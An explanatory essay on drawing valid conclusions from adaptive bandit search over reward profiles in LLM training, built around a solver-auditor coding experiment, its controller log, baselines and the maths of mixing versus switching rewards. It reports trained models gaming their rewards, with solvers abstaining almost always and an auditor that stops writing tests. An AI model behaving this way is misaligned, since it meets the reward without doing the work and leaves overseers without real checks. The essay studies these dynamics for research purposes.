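# Drawing valid conclusions about reward designs chosen by adaptive bandit search

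## How a bandit searches over reward profiles, and what it records

Language models can be trained with numerical rewards and penalties, which a designer has to choose. In an adaptive search over reward designs, the designer writes down several candidate sets of these numbers, and an algorithm switches between them during training based on the results so far. The algorithm often comes from the theory of multi-armed bandits, which covers repeated choices among options of unknown value.

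The search records how often the algorithm chose each candidate and how well each one seemed to do. The record includes averages and a ranking, as an ordinary experiment's would, but earlier results influenced what the algorithm measured next. Statisticians treat such adaptively collected data with special care because the usual averages and error bars can be wrong.

### Rewards, profiles and bandits

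*A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Lv and Xie, 2026) divides building a language model into two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text by training on a very large body of writing. Post-training then shapes its behaviour, for instance by tuning it on instructions or human preferences.

Reinforcement learning is one of the main tools of post-training, and *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a simple case. The model receives a prompt $X$, such as a maths question, and writes a completion $Y$ that contains its reasoning and its answer. A reward function turns the pair into a number $r(X,Y)$, perhaps 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to raise the expected reward

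$$\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mathcal{D},\;Y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid X)}\big[r(X,Y)\big],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of training prompts and $\pi_\theta$ is the model's distribution over completions.

A popular way to do this is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026), in *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, give the recipe: the model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, the reward function scores each, and the algorithm computes for answer $i$

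$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Answers with rewards above the group's mean become more likely, and those below it become less likely. Adding the same constant to every reward therefore changes nothing, so only the differences between rewards matter.

Many tasks have more outcomes than right and wrong. A model that writes code may produce a working program, produce a broken one, or decline to answer, and the designer must assign a number to each. A reward profile is a fixed list of these rewards and penalties, one for each possible outcome of a training episode. The principal's value is a separate score that measures the designer's real preferences on the trained model. The profile need not match those preferences, because it is only a means of getting the model to satisfy them. A designer who wants fewer broken programs might get that result by penalizing the model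 more for broken programs or by rewarding it more for declining, and nobody can tell in advance which works better.

The name "bandit" comes from slot machines, which are also called "one-armed bandits." A gambler faces a row of machines with unknown payouts, and every coin spent learning about one machine can't be spent on another. Each machine is an arm, and each play is a pull, which returns one noisy measurement. Trying arms of uncertain worth is exploration, and playing the arm that looks best is exploitation. Theorists commonly judge a bandit algorithm by its regret, the difference between its total reward and what the best arm would have returned over the same number of pulls. An algorithm with low regret soon stops pulling arms that look poor, so it learns little about them. This is fine for a gambler but makes things harder for someone who later wants to know how good each arm was.

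### The two loops

In a search over rewards, the arms are reward profiles. The running example here is a Princeton experiment from *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) that trained two language models side by side, a solver and an auditor. The solver reads a programming problem and either writes Python code or abstains. The auditor reads the problem and the code, then either writes a single test that should fail if the code has a bug, or abstains. The experimenters have correct tests for every problem, so they can tell afterwards whether the code worked and whether the auditor caught a real error.

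Agarwal and colleagues took the idea from the economics of law enforcement. Heavier penalties for bad code should make the solver more careful, but a careful solver leaves the auditor little to find, and an auditor that finds little may learn to stop looking. Good rewards have to keep the solver careful and the auditor looking, which makes them hard to set by hand.

The bandit algorithm that picks the profiles is the controller. One outer round of the procedure runs as follows.

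1. The controller picks a profile from the library.
2. The solver trains under that profile for 75 GRPO steps while the auditor stays frozen.
3. The auditor trains under the same profile for 75 steps, on fresh answers from the updated solver, which now stays frozen.
4. Both models work through held-out problems. A sandbox runs the code and the tests, and the outcomes give a noisy estimate of the principal's value.
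5. The controller adds this estimate to its record for the chosen profile.
6. Both models carry their weights into the next round.

Steps 2 and 3 form the inner loop, in which the models learn. The controller runs the outer loop, which is far slower because, as Agarwal and colleagues explain, if the profile changes before the models have adapted to it, the measurement no longer reflects that profile. They also tried other schedules with about the same total amount of training. Final results were best with 40 long rounds, worse with 80 medium ones, and worst with 160 short ones, though they ran each schedule only once.

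The last step in the list has a large effect on the statistics. Unlike a slot machine, whose payouts don't depend on earlier plays, the models start round 41 with everything they learned in rounds 1 to 40 under whichever profiles the controller picked. A measurement recorded for one profile therefore also includes the effects of the profiles used before it.

### How the controller picks

The Princeton controller uses Thompson sampling, which William Thompson published in 1933. It draws a random score for each profile, centred on that profile's average so far, and picks the profile with the highest score. The less data a profile has, the more widely its scores vary, so the controller can still pick a profile with little data when another has a higher average.

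In the plain Gaussian version, let $n_a$ be the number of times the controller has pulled profile $a$ so far, and $m_a$ the average of the measurements from those pulls. The profile's score is

$$\text{score}_a=m_a+\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n_a+1}}\,z_a,$$

where $z_a$ is a fresh random draw from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The controller picks the profile with the largest score. The constant $\sigma$ sets how adventurous the search is. The experimenter chooses it beforehand, and it need not equal the real noise in the measurements.

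A plain average gives a result from round 2 the same weight as one from round 79, which makes little sense when the models keep changing. So the main experiment used a discounted version that gradually forgets. For each profile the controller keeps a running sum $S_a$ of measured values and a running count $N_a$. After each round it multiplies every sum and every count by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. For the profile it has just pulled, it also adds the new measurement $y$ to the sum and 1 to the count:

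$$S_a\leftarrow\gamma S_a+y,\qquad N_a\leftarrow\gamma N_a+1.$$

The estimate for each profile is $\mu_a=S_a/N_a$. After a warm start in which it tries every profile, the controller draws scores by the same rule as before, with $\mu_a$ and $N_a$ in place of $m_a$ and $n_a$.

The discount factor $\gamma$ was 0.9, so a measurement loses a tenth of its remaining weight each round and has about 48% of its original weight after seven rounds. As the search continues, the sum of the counts $N_a$ over all profiles approaches $1/(1-0.9)=10$. However long the search runs, the controller has the equivalent of at most ten fresh measurements, shared among all the profiles.

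When the controller doesn't select a profile for a while, the profile's $S_a$ and $N_a$ shrink in proportion, so its estimate doesn't change. But as $N_a$ falls, the spread of its scores widens again towards $\sigma$. With several profiles in the draw, the highest score tends to come from one with a wide spread, so the controller keeps returning to profiles it hasn't selected recently.

### The Princeton experiment

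The solver and auditor both started from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, an open coding model with 7 billion parameters. The training set had 3,609 problems, about nine tenths of them from APPS, a collection of programming exercises, and the rest from two smaller sets. The controller chose among eight reward profiles over 80 outer rounds.

The default profile gives the solver 1 for code that passes the tests, -1 for faulty code that the auditor catches, and 0.1 for either abstaining or submitting faulty code that the auditor misses. The auditor gains 1 for a true catch and loses 1 for a false alarm. The other seven profiles each change a few of these entries. Two raise the reward for abstaining, to 0.20 and 0.55. One raises the penalty for a caught error to 1.8 and turns the 0.1 for an uncaught error into a loss of 0.2, and another shifts these entries in the opposite direction. The remaining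 three mostly adjust the auditor's side by increasing the reward for catches, the penalty for false alarms, or both agents' penalties for missed bugs.

The principal's value uses a different table. A correct solution scores highest, a caught bug scores less, abstention scores a small positive amount, and a silent failure (a wrong program that the auditor misses) gets a large penalty. The default profile therefore gives the solver a small reward in training for the outcome that is worst for the principal.

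For comparison, Agarwal and colleagues used the same number of optimizer steps to train three alternatives that never switched between reward profiles. In the fixed-binary run, the solver and auditor trained together under fixed rewards of 0 and 1. The fixed-default run used the default profile throughout. The solver-only run had no auditor and gave a reward of 1 for passing code and 0 for everything else.

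The experimenters judged the finished models with a separate evaluator, which used eight sampled answers to each of 200 held-out problems. Their main measure is the hallucination rate, the share of all answers that are attempted but wrong programs. This rate fell from 0.619 at the start to 0.286 at the end under the Thompson controller. The fixed-default run finished at 0.598, fixed-binary at 0.608 and solver-only at 0.622. The controller's final rate was 52% lower than the best of these.

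Several checks in the paper help to explain this large gap. A solver can lower its hallucination rate just by abstaining. When Agarwal and colleagues trained a solver alone with a reward of 0.1 for abstaining, it abstained on 97.5% of answers, hallucinated on 1% and solved almost nothing. The Thompson-trained solver also abstains a lot, but somewhat selectively. When the experimenters blocked abstention, 86% of answers failed on the problems the solver would have skipped, against 58% over the whole set. The fixed-default run broke down in the way the theory predicted. Partway through training, its auditor abstained 99.7% of the time, and silent failures kept the principal's value below zero. On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of contest problems, the drop in hallucinations largely carried over, but the gain in the principal's value did not.

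Each method had one training run with one random seed. The paper's 95% intervals account for the choice of problems, but not for variation between runs of the same method. The computing time required explains the lack of repeat runs, since the main run took a 20-hour allocation on three H100 graphics processors, or about three quarters of a processor-hour per pull.

### Reading the controller's log

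Agarwal and colleagues printed the controller's final state at the end of the main run. The table below shows that state, with an added column for the spread $\sigma/\sqrt{N_a+1}$ of the scores the controller would have drawn next, at $\sigma=0.55$.

| Profile | Pulls | Discounted pulls $N_a$ | Final estimate $\mu_a$ | Spread of next score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient on caught errors | 11 | 0.692 | 0.2777 | 0.42 |
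| Silent-failure penalty | 10 | 1.779 | 0.27148 | 0.33 |
| Default | 9 | 0.441 | 0.27146 | 0.46 |
| High abstention reward | 11 | 1.333 | 0.2701 | 0.36 |
| Averse to false alarms | 11 | 2.048 | 0.2669 | 0.32 |
| Audit-seeking | 10 | 1.570 | 0.2662 | 0.34 |
| Strict on caught errors | 10 | 1.877 | 0.2628 | 0.32 |
| Medium abstention reward | 8 | 0.259 | 0.2603 | 0.49 |

The estimates come from the evaluator inside the training loop, so they are not directly comparable with results from the separate 200-problem test.

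The controller made 80 pulls over eight profiles, an average of ten each, and each profile's count was within two of that. It did not settle on a favourite, and three profiles tied for the most pulls at 11 each. The default ranked seventh, which matters for what the fixed-default baseline represents. Picking a profile uniformly at random each round would produce counts this even in fewer than one run in a hundred. The likely cause of this evenness is the discounting, which leads the controller to return to neglected profiles.

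The estimates are just as close together, spanning 0.0174 from lowest to highest. The random spread in the scores is about 0.32 to 0.49, which is 18 to 28 times as wide. In the next draw, the lowest-ranked profile would score better than the highest-ranked one 49% of the time. By the end, the estimates therefore had almost no influence on which profile the controller picked, though it was somewhat more likely to pick profiles it had not used lately.

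This doesn't prove that the profiles are equally good, because the spread follows from the experimenter's choice of $\sigma$. It describes how the controller chose, and the real measurement noise could be larger or smaller. But it does weaken any claim that the controller found the good profiles and then stuck with them. Agarwal and colleagues make a version of that claim when they write that the Thompson run pulls away from the static baselines "after finding high-value reward profiles". The run did pull away, but there is little sign in the log that finding particular profiles was the reason.

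The discounted pulls sum to 10, as the formula requires, but some estimates rest on a tiny share of that total. The top-ranked profile's estimate rests on 0.69 discounted pulls, which is less than one fresh measurement. A new pull has weight 1 and loses a tenth of its weight each round, so the controller last used that profile at least four rounds earlier. It last used the bottom-ranked profile at least 13 rounds earlier. The models kept training in the meantime, so the ranking compares profiles measured at different stages of training.

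The paper also gives inconsistent values for $\sigma$, listing 0.55 for the main controller in its hyperparameter table and 0.65 in the appendix that describes the algorithm. With the larger value, the spread grows to between 21 and 33 times the range of the estimates, which doesn't change the interpretation. The discrepancy would matter more for reconstructing selection probabilities, the chance each profile had of being picked in a given round.

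More basically, that reconstruction is impossible because the log holds only the controller's final state. It does not list the profile used, the value returned, or the selection probabilities in each round. Without that sequence, a reader cannot tell whether the principal's value rose similarly under every profile as the models improved, or jumped after certain profiles.

### Other searches of this kind

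Letting a bandit choose rewards predates today's language models. *DORB* (Pasunuru, Guo and Bansal, 2020) trained text generators whose output could be scored in several ways, such as by overlap with a reference text or by whether a second model could answer the generated question. Each measure was an arm. The bandit, an algorithm called Exp3, chose which measure to use as the reward for the next stretch of training, and its feedback was the average of all the scaled measures on validation data. *DORB* therefore already separated the training reward from the principal's value. In a footnote, the paper reports a control that chose the measures at random. On question generation, the control scored 18.31 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap, compared with 18.68 for the single-bandit system.

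*LASeR* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), presented at NeurIPS, uses a bandit to choose among reward models instead of reward profiles. A reward model is a trained network that scores answers, usually as a stand-in for human judgement. The bandit chose one of four reward models for each batch of prompts, taking the prompts' content into account. This method averaged 76.32% accuracy over three reasoning benchmarks, compared with 74.74% for random choice among the same four. The bandit's feedback was the negative of the training loss, not a held-out measurement. A low loss means that the language model has learned to tell the preferred answers from the rejected ones, but it could learn that even from a reward model that ranks answers badly. A high score in this bandit's record is therefore weaker evidence of quality than a high score in the Princeton log.

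Other searches adapt without a bandit. Ahmadi and colleagues had a language model write 50 reward functions for maths problems, in five batches of ten. They trained a fresh copy of a 3-billion-parameter model under each one, ranked the results on the GSM8K test questions, and included the ranking in the prompt for the next batch. Using a fresh copy each time avoids mixing the effects of different reward functions, which happens when weights are carried forward. The best combination of rewards scored 0.795 on F1, a measure that balances correct answers against missing ones, and the runner-up scored 0.789. Across three training seeds the winner ranged from 0.771 to 0.795, so changing only the seed moved the score by four times the winning margin, and they call that comparison exploratory.

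The authors interpret their random control less carefully. Five rewards drawn at random from the 50 gave an F1 of 0.047, and the authors conclude that the ranked feedback loop drives the gain. But the draw included one reward that ruins training on its own, and all five came from the pool that the feedback loop had produced. The result is good evidence for screening out harmful rewards, but it hardly shows what the feedback contributed.

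### What people claim from such records

The most obvious claim is that one profile won, either because it has the highest estimate or because the controller chose it most often. These two definitions give different results in the Princeton log, where one profile has the highest estimate but three are tied for most often chosen.

Others treat the bandit's choices as evidence about the rewards. Nguyen and colleagues found that their system used one reward model for about half of the maths prompts and favoured two others for creative writing. They suggest using how often each model is chosen to judge reward models in untested domains. Pasunuru and colleagues saw the bandit's probabilities shift between measures during training, and took this as a sign that dynamic switching is important. But Exp3's probabilities would also shift if all the arms were equally good, because every noisy score raises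 the chosen arm's weight.

Agarwal and colleagues use the log to argue that training on the default profile throughout was a strong baseline, since the default ended third of eight, within 0.0063 of the top estimate. But the controller used the default for only nine of 80 rounds, on models that the seven other profiles had also trained, so the estimate doesn't measure the effect of training on the default throughout.

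The most ambitious claim is that the search as a whole, by choosing rewards adaptively, produces a better model than fixed rewards do. The evidence comes mainly from the trained model's final score (0.286 against 0.598 in the Princeton case) and less from the controller's log. But the winning run differed from the fixed ones in two ways, because its rewards kept changing and past results guided the changes.

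## Deciding what the claim is about: one profile, a mixture, or the search itself

The Thompson run also used different reward settings from the fixed runs. Seven of the eight profiles in its library differ from the default, and those seven together accounted for 71 of the 80 training rounds. The run's low hallucination rate could therefore come from better rewards, from switching between rewards, or from the controller's use of past results.

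Each of these explanations is a claim about a different quantity, which statisticians call the target of inference. A researcher has to choose the target before computing averages or error bars, because data that are informative about one target can be useless for another.

### Six possible targets

Suppose training starts from a checkpoint (a saved set of model weights) $\theta_0$ and runs for $K$ outer rounds under profiles $a_1,\dots,a_K$, ending with weights $\theta_K$. Let $W(\theta_K)$ be the principal's value of the result. The simplest target is the value of one named profile $a$, used throughout:

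$$V(a)=\mathbb{E}\big[W(\theta_K)\mid a_1=\dots=a_K=a\big].$$

The expectation averages over random seeds, so $V(a)$ describes what training under $a$ tends to produce. It also depends on the starting checkpoint and the length of training, and a claim about it is incomplete without both. Agarwal and colleagues paired eight saved solvers with eight saved auditors from the Thompson run and scored all 64 combinations. Their results suggest how much the stage of training matters. The two untrained models scored -0.053 together, and the two final models scored 0.213. That difference is about 15 times the gap between the highest and lowest profile estimates in the controller's log, although the log comes from a different evaluator.

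The other targets change what happens between the start and the end.

| Target | Question it answers | What a repeat run would use |
|---|---|---|
| One named profile | How good is a model trained on these rewards throughout? | The same profile, a new seed |
| The winner | How good is the profile that the search singled out? | That profile throughout, a new seed |
| The average profile | Would one blended set of rewards do the job? | The blend throughout, a new seed |
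| Random rotation | Does switching help when results don't guide it? | A new random sequence, a new seed |
| The replayed schedule | Does this particular sequence work again? | The recorded sequence, a new seed |
| The controller | How good is the model that a fresh search produces? | A new search, free to choose another sequence |

Unlike the controller, a replayed schedule applies the profiles in a fixed order, whatever results the solver produces. If the controller picked a strict profile in round 30 because the solver had just become careless, a replay would impose that profile in round 30 even if the new solver is careful at that point, whereas a new search would choose a profile based on the new solver's results.

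"The winner" is also ambiguous. It can mean the particular profile that one search selected, which has a fixed value like any other profile. This is the meaning that matters to someone about to deploy that profile. It can also mean whatever profile the search would select, with its value averaged over repeats of the whole search, which is what someone deciding whether to adopt the search method needs to know.

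With these definitions, the advantage of the controller over the default splits into parts:

$$V_{\text{controller}}-V_{\text{default}}=\underbrace{(V_{\text{controller}}-V_{\text{rotation}})}_{\text{using the results}}+\underbrace{(V_{\text{rotation}}-V_{\text{average}})}_{\text{switching}}+\underbrace{(V_{\text{average}}-V_{\text{default}})}_{\text{different numbers}}.$$

The same split applies to the hallucination rate. In the Princeton runs, one of each kind, the left side is a reduction of 0.312. Agarwal and colleagues trained neither a rotation nor an average profile, so the three terms on the right are unknown. Any one of them could account for the whole reduction, and some could be negative.

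The controller's log doesn't fill the gap. Its estimates include the effects of earlier profiles, so they match none of the six targets.

### The argument over the baseline

A commenter raised this problem in May 2026, soon after the paper appeared, when one of its authors presented the work on an online forum. The commenter asked why the fixed-default baseline should count as strong, since the default seemed to do well at the end of the search but only in the "ecosystem" that the other profiles had created. The author answered that all the baselines used matched compute and that one of them trained on the bandit's most popular profile.

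The commenter was still puzzled, because if the bandit keeps drawing different profiles, the models are trained on something like a weighted average of them, and that average seemed the more natural comparison. The commenter asked for a numerical comparison between the average and the default, which would be easy, and for a training run on the average, but didn't insist on the run because it would be hard.

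The author called this a good suggestion and offered to add it to the experiments, but did not expect it to change the results. The author also argued that the paper's conclusion would hold even if the average did well, because finding the average requires running the bandit first.

In the November 2026 version of the paper, the fixed baseline is the default profile, which was one of the least used. The author may have had earlier results in mind, since the forum post reports a hallucination reduction of roughly 32% on validation problems and the November version reports 52%. The November version instead justifies the default by that profile's final estimate, and it has no run on the average profile.

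### What the average profile contains

The numerical comparison needs only the reward tables and pull counts that Agarwal and colleagues published. The table below shows every entry that varies across the library, with penalties as negative numbers. The plain average weights all eight profiles equally, while the pull-weighted average weights each profile by how often the controller chose it.

| Outcome | Default | Plain average | Pull-weighted average |
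|---|---|---|---|
| Solver abstains | 0.100 | 0.169 | 0.172 |
| Solver's error, caught | -1.000 | -1.025 | -1.018 |
| Solver's error, not caught | 0.100 | 0.013 | 0.016 |
| Auditor catches a real error | 1.000 | 1.056 | 1.053 |
| Auditor raises a false alarm | -1.000 | -1.031 | -1.040 |
| Auditor's test misses the bug | -0.150 | -0.331 | -0.329 |
| Auditor abstains on faulty code | 0.000 | -0.069 | -0.069 |
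| Auditor abstains on correct code | 0.050 | 0.044 | 0.044 |
| Auditor's output is invalid | -2.000 | -1.650 | -1.638 |

The two averages are almost the same because the controller used all the profiles about equally often. The largest difference is 0.0125, in the penalty for invalid output. The author's reply doesn't hold for this run, because anyone with the library could have computed the plain average before the search began, and the search added almost nothing to it.

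The reply would be stronger if the controller had settled on two or three profiles, because the pull-weighted average, unlike the plain average, would then reflect what the search had learned. The bandit also didn't write the library of profiles, though the author could rightly say that somebody had to write a sensible one.

Weighting the profiles by discounted pulls, which favour recent rounds, gives a somewhat different blend, in which the solver's reward for an uncaught error falls to -0.055 and the auditor's penalty for a missed bug rises to 0.39. These weights mostly reflect which profiles the controller had used recently. They are a poor guide to which profiles were good, because the controller's estimates had little influence on its choices by then.

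Both averages differ from the default in ways that could matter. The largest change for the solver is in how the reward for abstaining compares with the reward for an undetected error. Under the default, both rewards are 0.1. Under either average, the reward for abstaining is about 0.16 higher.

### Why the default profile failed

When Agarwal and colleagues tested the fixed-default models after round 46, the principal's value was -0.166 because the auditor had almost stopped writing tests. The final pair scored -0.7475 on LiveCodeBench for the same reason.

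On held-out problems, the solver's hallucination rate was still 0.598 at the end of the run, so the auditor had plenty of bugs to find. This weakens their explanation, which is the trap their theory predicts, where a better solver leaves the auditor too little to find. How the auditor's options were rewarded probably mattered as well.

Let $b$ be the share of programs with a bug, $c$ the chance that a test exposes a bug when there is one, and $f$ the chance that a test raises a false alarm on correct code. Leaving aside invalid outputs, writing a test under the default profile pays more on average than abstaining if

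$$b\,\big[c-0.15(1-c)\big]-(1-b)f>0.05\,(1-b).$$

With $b=0.6$, the auditor has to catch at least 16% of the bugs for testing to be worthwhile, even if it never raises a false alarm. With false alarms on 10% of correct programs, the threshold rises to 22%. A small model that writes one test per program may well fall short of that early in training. Once it stops writing tests, there are no successful tests for training to reinforce.

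The average profile does not fix this, because it raises the penalty for a failed test more than the penalty for silence. The penalty for writing a test that misses the bug rises from 0.15 to 0.33, while the penalty for staying silent on faulty code rises only from 0 to 0.069. With the same $b$, the catch rate at which testing becomes worthwhile rises to 21% without false alarms and to 26% with false alarms on 10% of correct programs.

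Invalid outputs have the opposite effect, because the average profile penalizes them less. If more than about 5% of the auditor's tests are invalid, the average profile is the more lenient of the two. Agarwal and colleagues don't report that share, so we can't tell whether the average profile would keep the auditor active.

The solver's side is clearer. Because GRPO normalizes rewards within each group, adding a constant to all of them or multiplying them all by a positive number changes nothing. When the auditor is silent, it catches none of the solver's errors, and the default profile gives the solver 1 for a correct program and 0.1 for everything else. Subtracting 0.1 and dividing by 0.9 turns these rewards into 1 and 0, the same as in the solver-only run. The fixed-binary run also used 1 and 0 for its solver, whatever its auditor did.

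So the three baselines were much more alike than they look. One trained the solver on these rewards with no auditor, another added an auditor that couldn't affect the solver's reward, and the fixed-default run ended up with the same rewards once its auditor became inactive. Their final hallucination rates are correspondingly close, within 0.024 of one another. Unlike the Thompson library, the baselines gave the solver no lasting incentive to abstain rather than guess.

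After the same rescaling, and with a silent auditor, the average profile gives the solver a reward of 1 for a correct program, 0 for a wrong one and 0.16 for abstaining. In a nearly identical experiment, Agarwal and colleagues trained a solver alone with a reward of 0.1 for abstaining, and it abstained almost every time. A solver trained on the average profile could easily do the same. Its hallucination rate would then be far below the controller's 0.286, but it would solve almost nothing.

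That result would still beat the static baselines on the principal's value. A solver that always abstains scores 0.1, whereas fixed-default stayed below zero and fixed-binary finished near zero. It would lose to the Thompson pair, which scored 0.213. The average profile could therefore beat the controller on the paper's headline measure and lose to it on the measure the controller was meant to raise. Defining a target of inference therefore requires specifying the outcome measure as well as the training procedure.

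### When mixing rewards equals switching between them

The commenter's intuition, that a model trained on shifting rewards experiences their average, has a precise basis. The expected reward of a model with weights $\theta$ on a prompt $x$ is $\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)$, and only the probabilities depend on $\theta$. Since $\nabla\pi_\theta=\pi_\theta\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, the gradient is

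$$g(\theta;r)=\mathbb{E}\big[r(X,Y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(Y\mid X)\big].$$

This is the policy gradient, the direction in which a small change of weights raises expected reward fastest. The reward enters it as a simple multiplier. If $w_a$ is the probability of picking profile $a$, and $\bar r=\sum_a w_a r_a$ is the average profile, then

$$\sum_a w_a\,g(\theta;r_a)=g(\theta;\bar r).$$

If a single learner takes one plain gradient step from fixed weights, picking a profile at random therefore moves the weights, on average, exactly as using the average profile would. The random choice adds noise but no bias.

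After that step the weights have changed, and the next gradient depends on where they went. Take two profiles, A and B, with gradients $g_A$ and $g_B$, and let $H_A$ and $H_B$ be the matrices that describe how those gradients change as the weights move. If the model trains for $n$ steps of size $\eta$ on A and then $n$ steps on B, it ends up at a slightly different place than if it had trained on B first. To leading order the difference is

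$$(n\eta)^2\,\big(H_B\,g_A-H_A\,g_B\big).$$

The main movement grows in proportion to $n\eta$, and this order effect grows in proportion to $(n\eta)^2$. As long as the approximation holds, the ratio of the order effect to the main movement is therefore about 75 times as large for blocks of 75 steps as for single steps. Frequent switching stays close to averaging, but long blocks can move far from it.

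That gives another way to read the test in which Agarwal and colleagues varied the length of the rounds. The schedule with the shortest rounds should most resemble training on a blend, and it did worst, which may be a sign that blending loses something. But shorter rounds also gave the controller noisier feedback, which is the explanation they prefer. With one run per schedule, the ranking could also be due to chance.

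### How GRPO and a second learner break the equivalence

In the Princeton setup, mixing and switching differ even for a single step because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which depends on the profile. The update is therefore not linear in the reward.

On a hard problem, the solver's eight answers might be four abstentions and four wrong programs, with the auditor catching none of the errors. The advantages then depend only on whether abstaining earns more than an uncaught error. If it does, normalization gives every abstention an advantage of +1 and every wrong program -1, whether the gap in reward is 0.1 or 0.65. If abstaining earns less, the signs flip. If the two rewards are equal, the group has no effect on training.

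Four profiles in the library favour abstaining, and the controller used them in 39 rounds. It used the lenient profile, which favours the wrong program, in 11 rounds. It used the other three, including the default, in 30 rounds, and these treat abstaining and the wrong program alike. If such groups came up equally often in every round, the net push towards abstaining would be $(39-11)/80=0.35$ of full strength. The average profile always favours abstaining, so it would push at full strength, nearly three times as hard. Without the division, the mixture and the average profile would push equally hard.

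This makes abstention collapse a greater danger under the average profile than under rotation. It may also help explain the collapse in the solver-only test. A solver that knew its own chances would have abstained there only on problems it had less than a one-in-ten chance of solving. But whenever all the attempts in a group fail, normalization turns the small bonus for abstaining into a full-strength signal. Agarwal and colleagues also trained without the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, so nothing kept the solver from moving toward abstention.

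The same effect applies to the auditor, whose eight outputs in a group all respond to one fixed program. If the program is correct and the tests are harmless, the default profile gives 0 for a test and 0.05 for abstaining, and normalization scales this difference up into a full-strength push towards abstaining. The average profile gives 0.044 for abstaining and produces an equally strong push. Under rotation, the audit-seeking and silent-failure profiles set the abstaining reward to 0, which removes the push in 20 of the 80 rounds. Switching between profiles therefore reduces the push in a way that no blend of them can.

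The optimizer adds a smaller complication. The experiment used AdamW, which scales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, so even a linear gradient would not give a linear update.

Having two learners matters more. For a fixed auditor, the solver's expected reward is linear in its reward profile, but the auditor adapts to the solver and the solver adapts back. In the simplest version of the theory in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, the solver gains $\Omega$ from passing off a bad answer, and an audit that catches it costs the solver the gap between the reward $r_A$ for a good answer and the reward $r_M$ for a caught one. The solver is indifferent between honest and bad answers when the probability of an audit is

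$$q^*=\frac{\Omega}{r_A-r_M}.$$

At equilibrium, heavier penalties lead to less auditing, which economists call the paradox of penalties. The reward gap between a correct program and a caught error is in the denominator of the audit rate, so averaging two profiles' rewards doesn't average their audit rates. The gap is 2.8 under the strict profile and 1.4 under the lenient one. With $\Omega=0.7$, the equilibrium audit rates are 25% and 50%, which average 37.5%. Blending the profiles gives a gap of 2.1 and an audit rate of 33%. If both models reached equilibrium under each profile in turn, alternating between the profiles would produce more auditing than blending them.

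They may not settle at all. Agarwal and colleagues cite results showing that learners in such games can circle around an equilibrium without reaching it, so they judge the trained models directly instead of relying on the formula. The forum commenter suggested a related experiment, in which a pair that performs well keeps training with the rewards frozen. If performance then fell, only rewards that keep changing could sustain the good state. This experiment would measure the value of a fixed profile from a late checkpoint, which could be very different from its value from the start of training.

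### When changing rewards achieve what no fixed reward can

For some goals, theory shows that a fixed reward is inadequate even with a single learner. Suppose a designer wants a solver to abstain on 20% of a batch of problems that the solver can't tell apart. If it abstains with probability $p$, its expected reward is $p\,r_{\text{abstain}}+(1-p)\,r_{\text{attempt}}$, which is linear in $p$. The best $p$ is therefore 0 or 1, unless the two rewards are equal, in which case every $p$ is equally good, so no fixed pair of rewards makes 20% the unique best choice. The designer can instead steer the solver to 20% by lowering the reward for abstaining whenever the rate is above 20% and raising it whenever the rate is below.

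Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, treat this kind of goal in general. A Markov decision process, or MDP, is the standard model of an agent that moves between states by choosing actions. Let $d$ list the long-run share of time that the agent spends on each combination of state and action. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes a linear function of $d$. A convex MDP instead minimizes a convex function $f(d)$, such as the squared distance from a desired pattern of behaviour. Zahavy and colleagues show that fixed rewards can't express all such goals, and they rewrite the problem as a game:

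$$\min_d f(d)=\min_d\max_\lambda\big[\lambda\cdot d-f^*(\lambda)\big],$$

where $f^*$ is a companion function of $f$ known as its Fenchel conjugate. For any fixed $\lambda$, the agent faces an ordinary problem with reward $-\lambda$. A second player keeps adjusting $\lambda$ in response to what the agent does, so the reward for overused actions falls.

A similar difficulty arises when an agent must accumulate enough of several rewards at once. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) give a simple example in which no weighted sum of the rewards leads to the desired policy. They instead assign a multiplier to each requirement, adjust the multipliers as the agent runs, and include their current values in the agent's input. The agent can then focus on whichever requirement is falling behind, and they prove that its actions follow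 the optimal policy.

The remedy depends on the agent seeing the multipliers and on someone updating them while the agent is in use. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) describes a similar requirement for agents whose input includes the rewards accumulated so far. It discusses one possible solution, which is to learn a model of the expected rewards during training and use it to supply the missing input after deployment.

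These results support the Princeton controller less than they might seem to. The principal's value is an average of table entries over outcomes, so it is linear in how often each outcome occurs. If a designer used that table as a fixed reward for both models, the best joint behaviour would also be an equilibrium, because neither model could gain by departing from it. Training might not find that equilibrium, and Agarwal and colleagues did not try this baseline, but the goal does not require rewards that change. Their models also can't use the remedy of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, because the prompts contain the problem and the instructions but not the current profile. Any effect of the changing rewards therefore has to end up in the weights.

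Game theory has one more result in favour of processes that never settle. In a two-player zero-sum game, let $x^\top A\,y$ be what one player wins and the other loses when they use mixed strategies $x$ and $y$. Suppose that after many rounds neither player could have done better by more than $\varepsilon$ per round with any single strategy. Write $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ for their average strategies over time and $v$ for the average payoff. Then

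$$\max_x x^\top A\,\bar y-\varepsilon\;\le\;v\;\le\;\min_y \bar x^\top A\,y+\varepsilon,$$

so neither player can gain more than $2\varepsilon$ by abandoning the average strategies. The players may circle forever while their averages approach an equilibrium.

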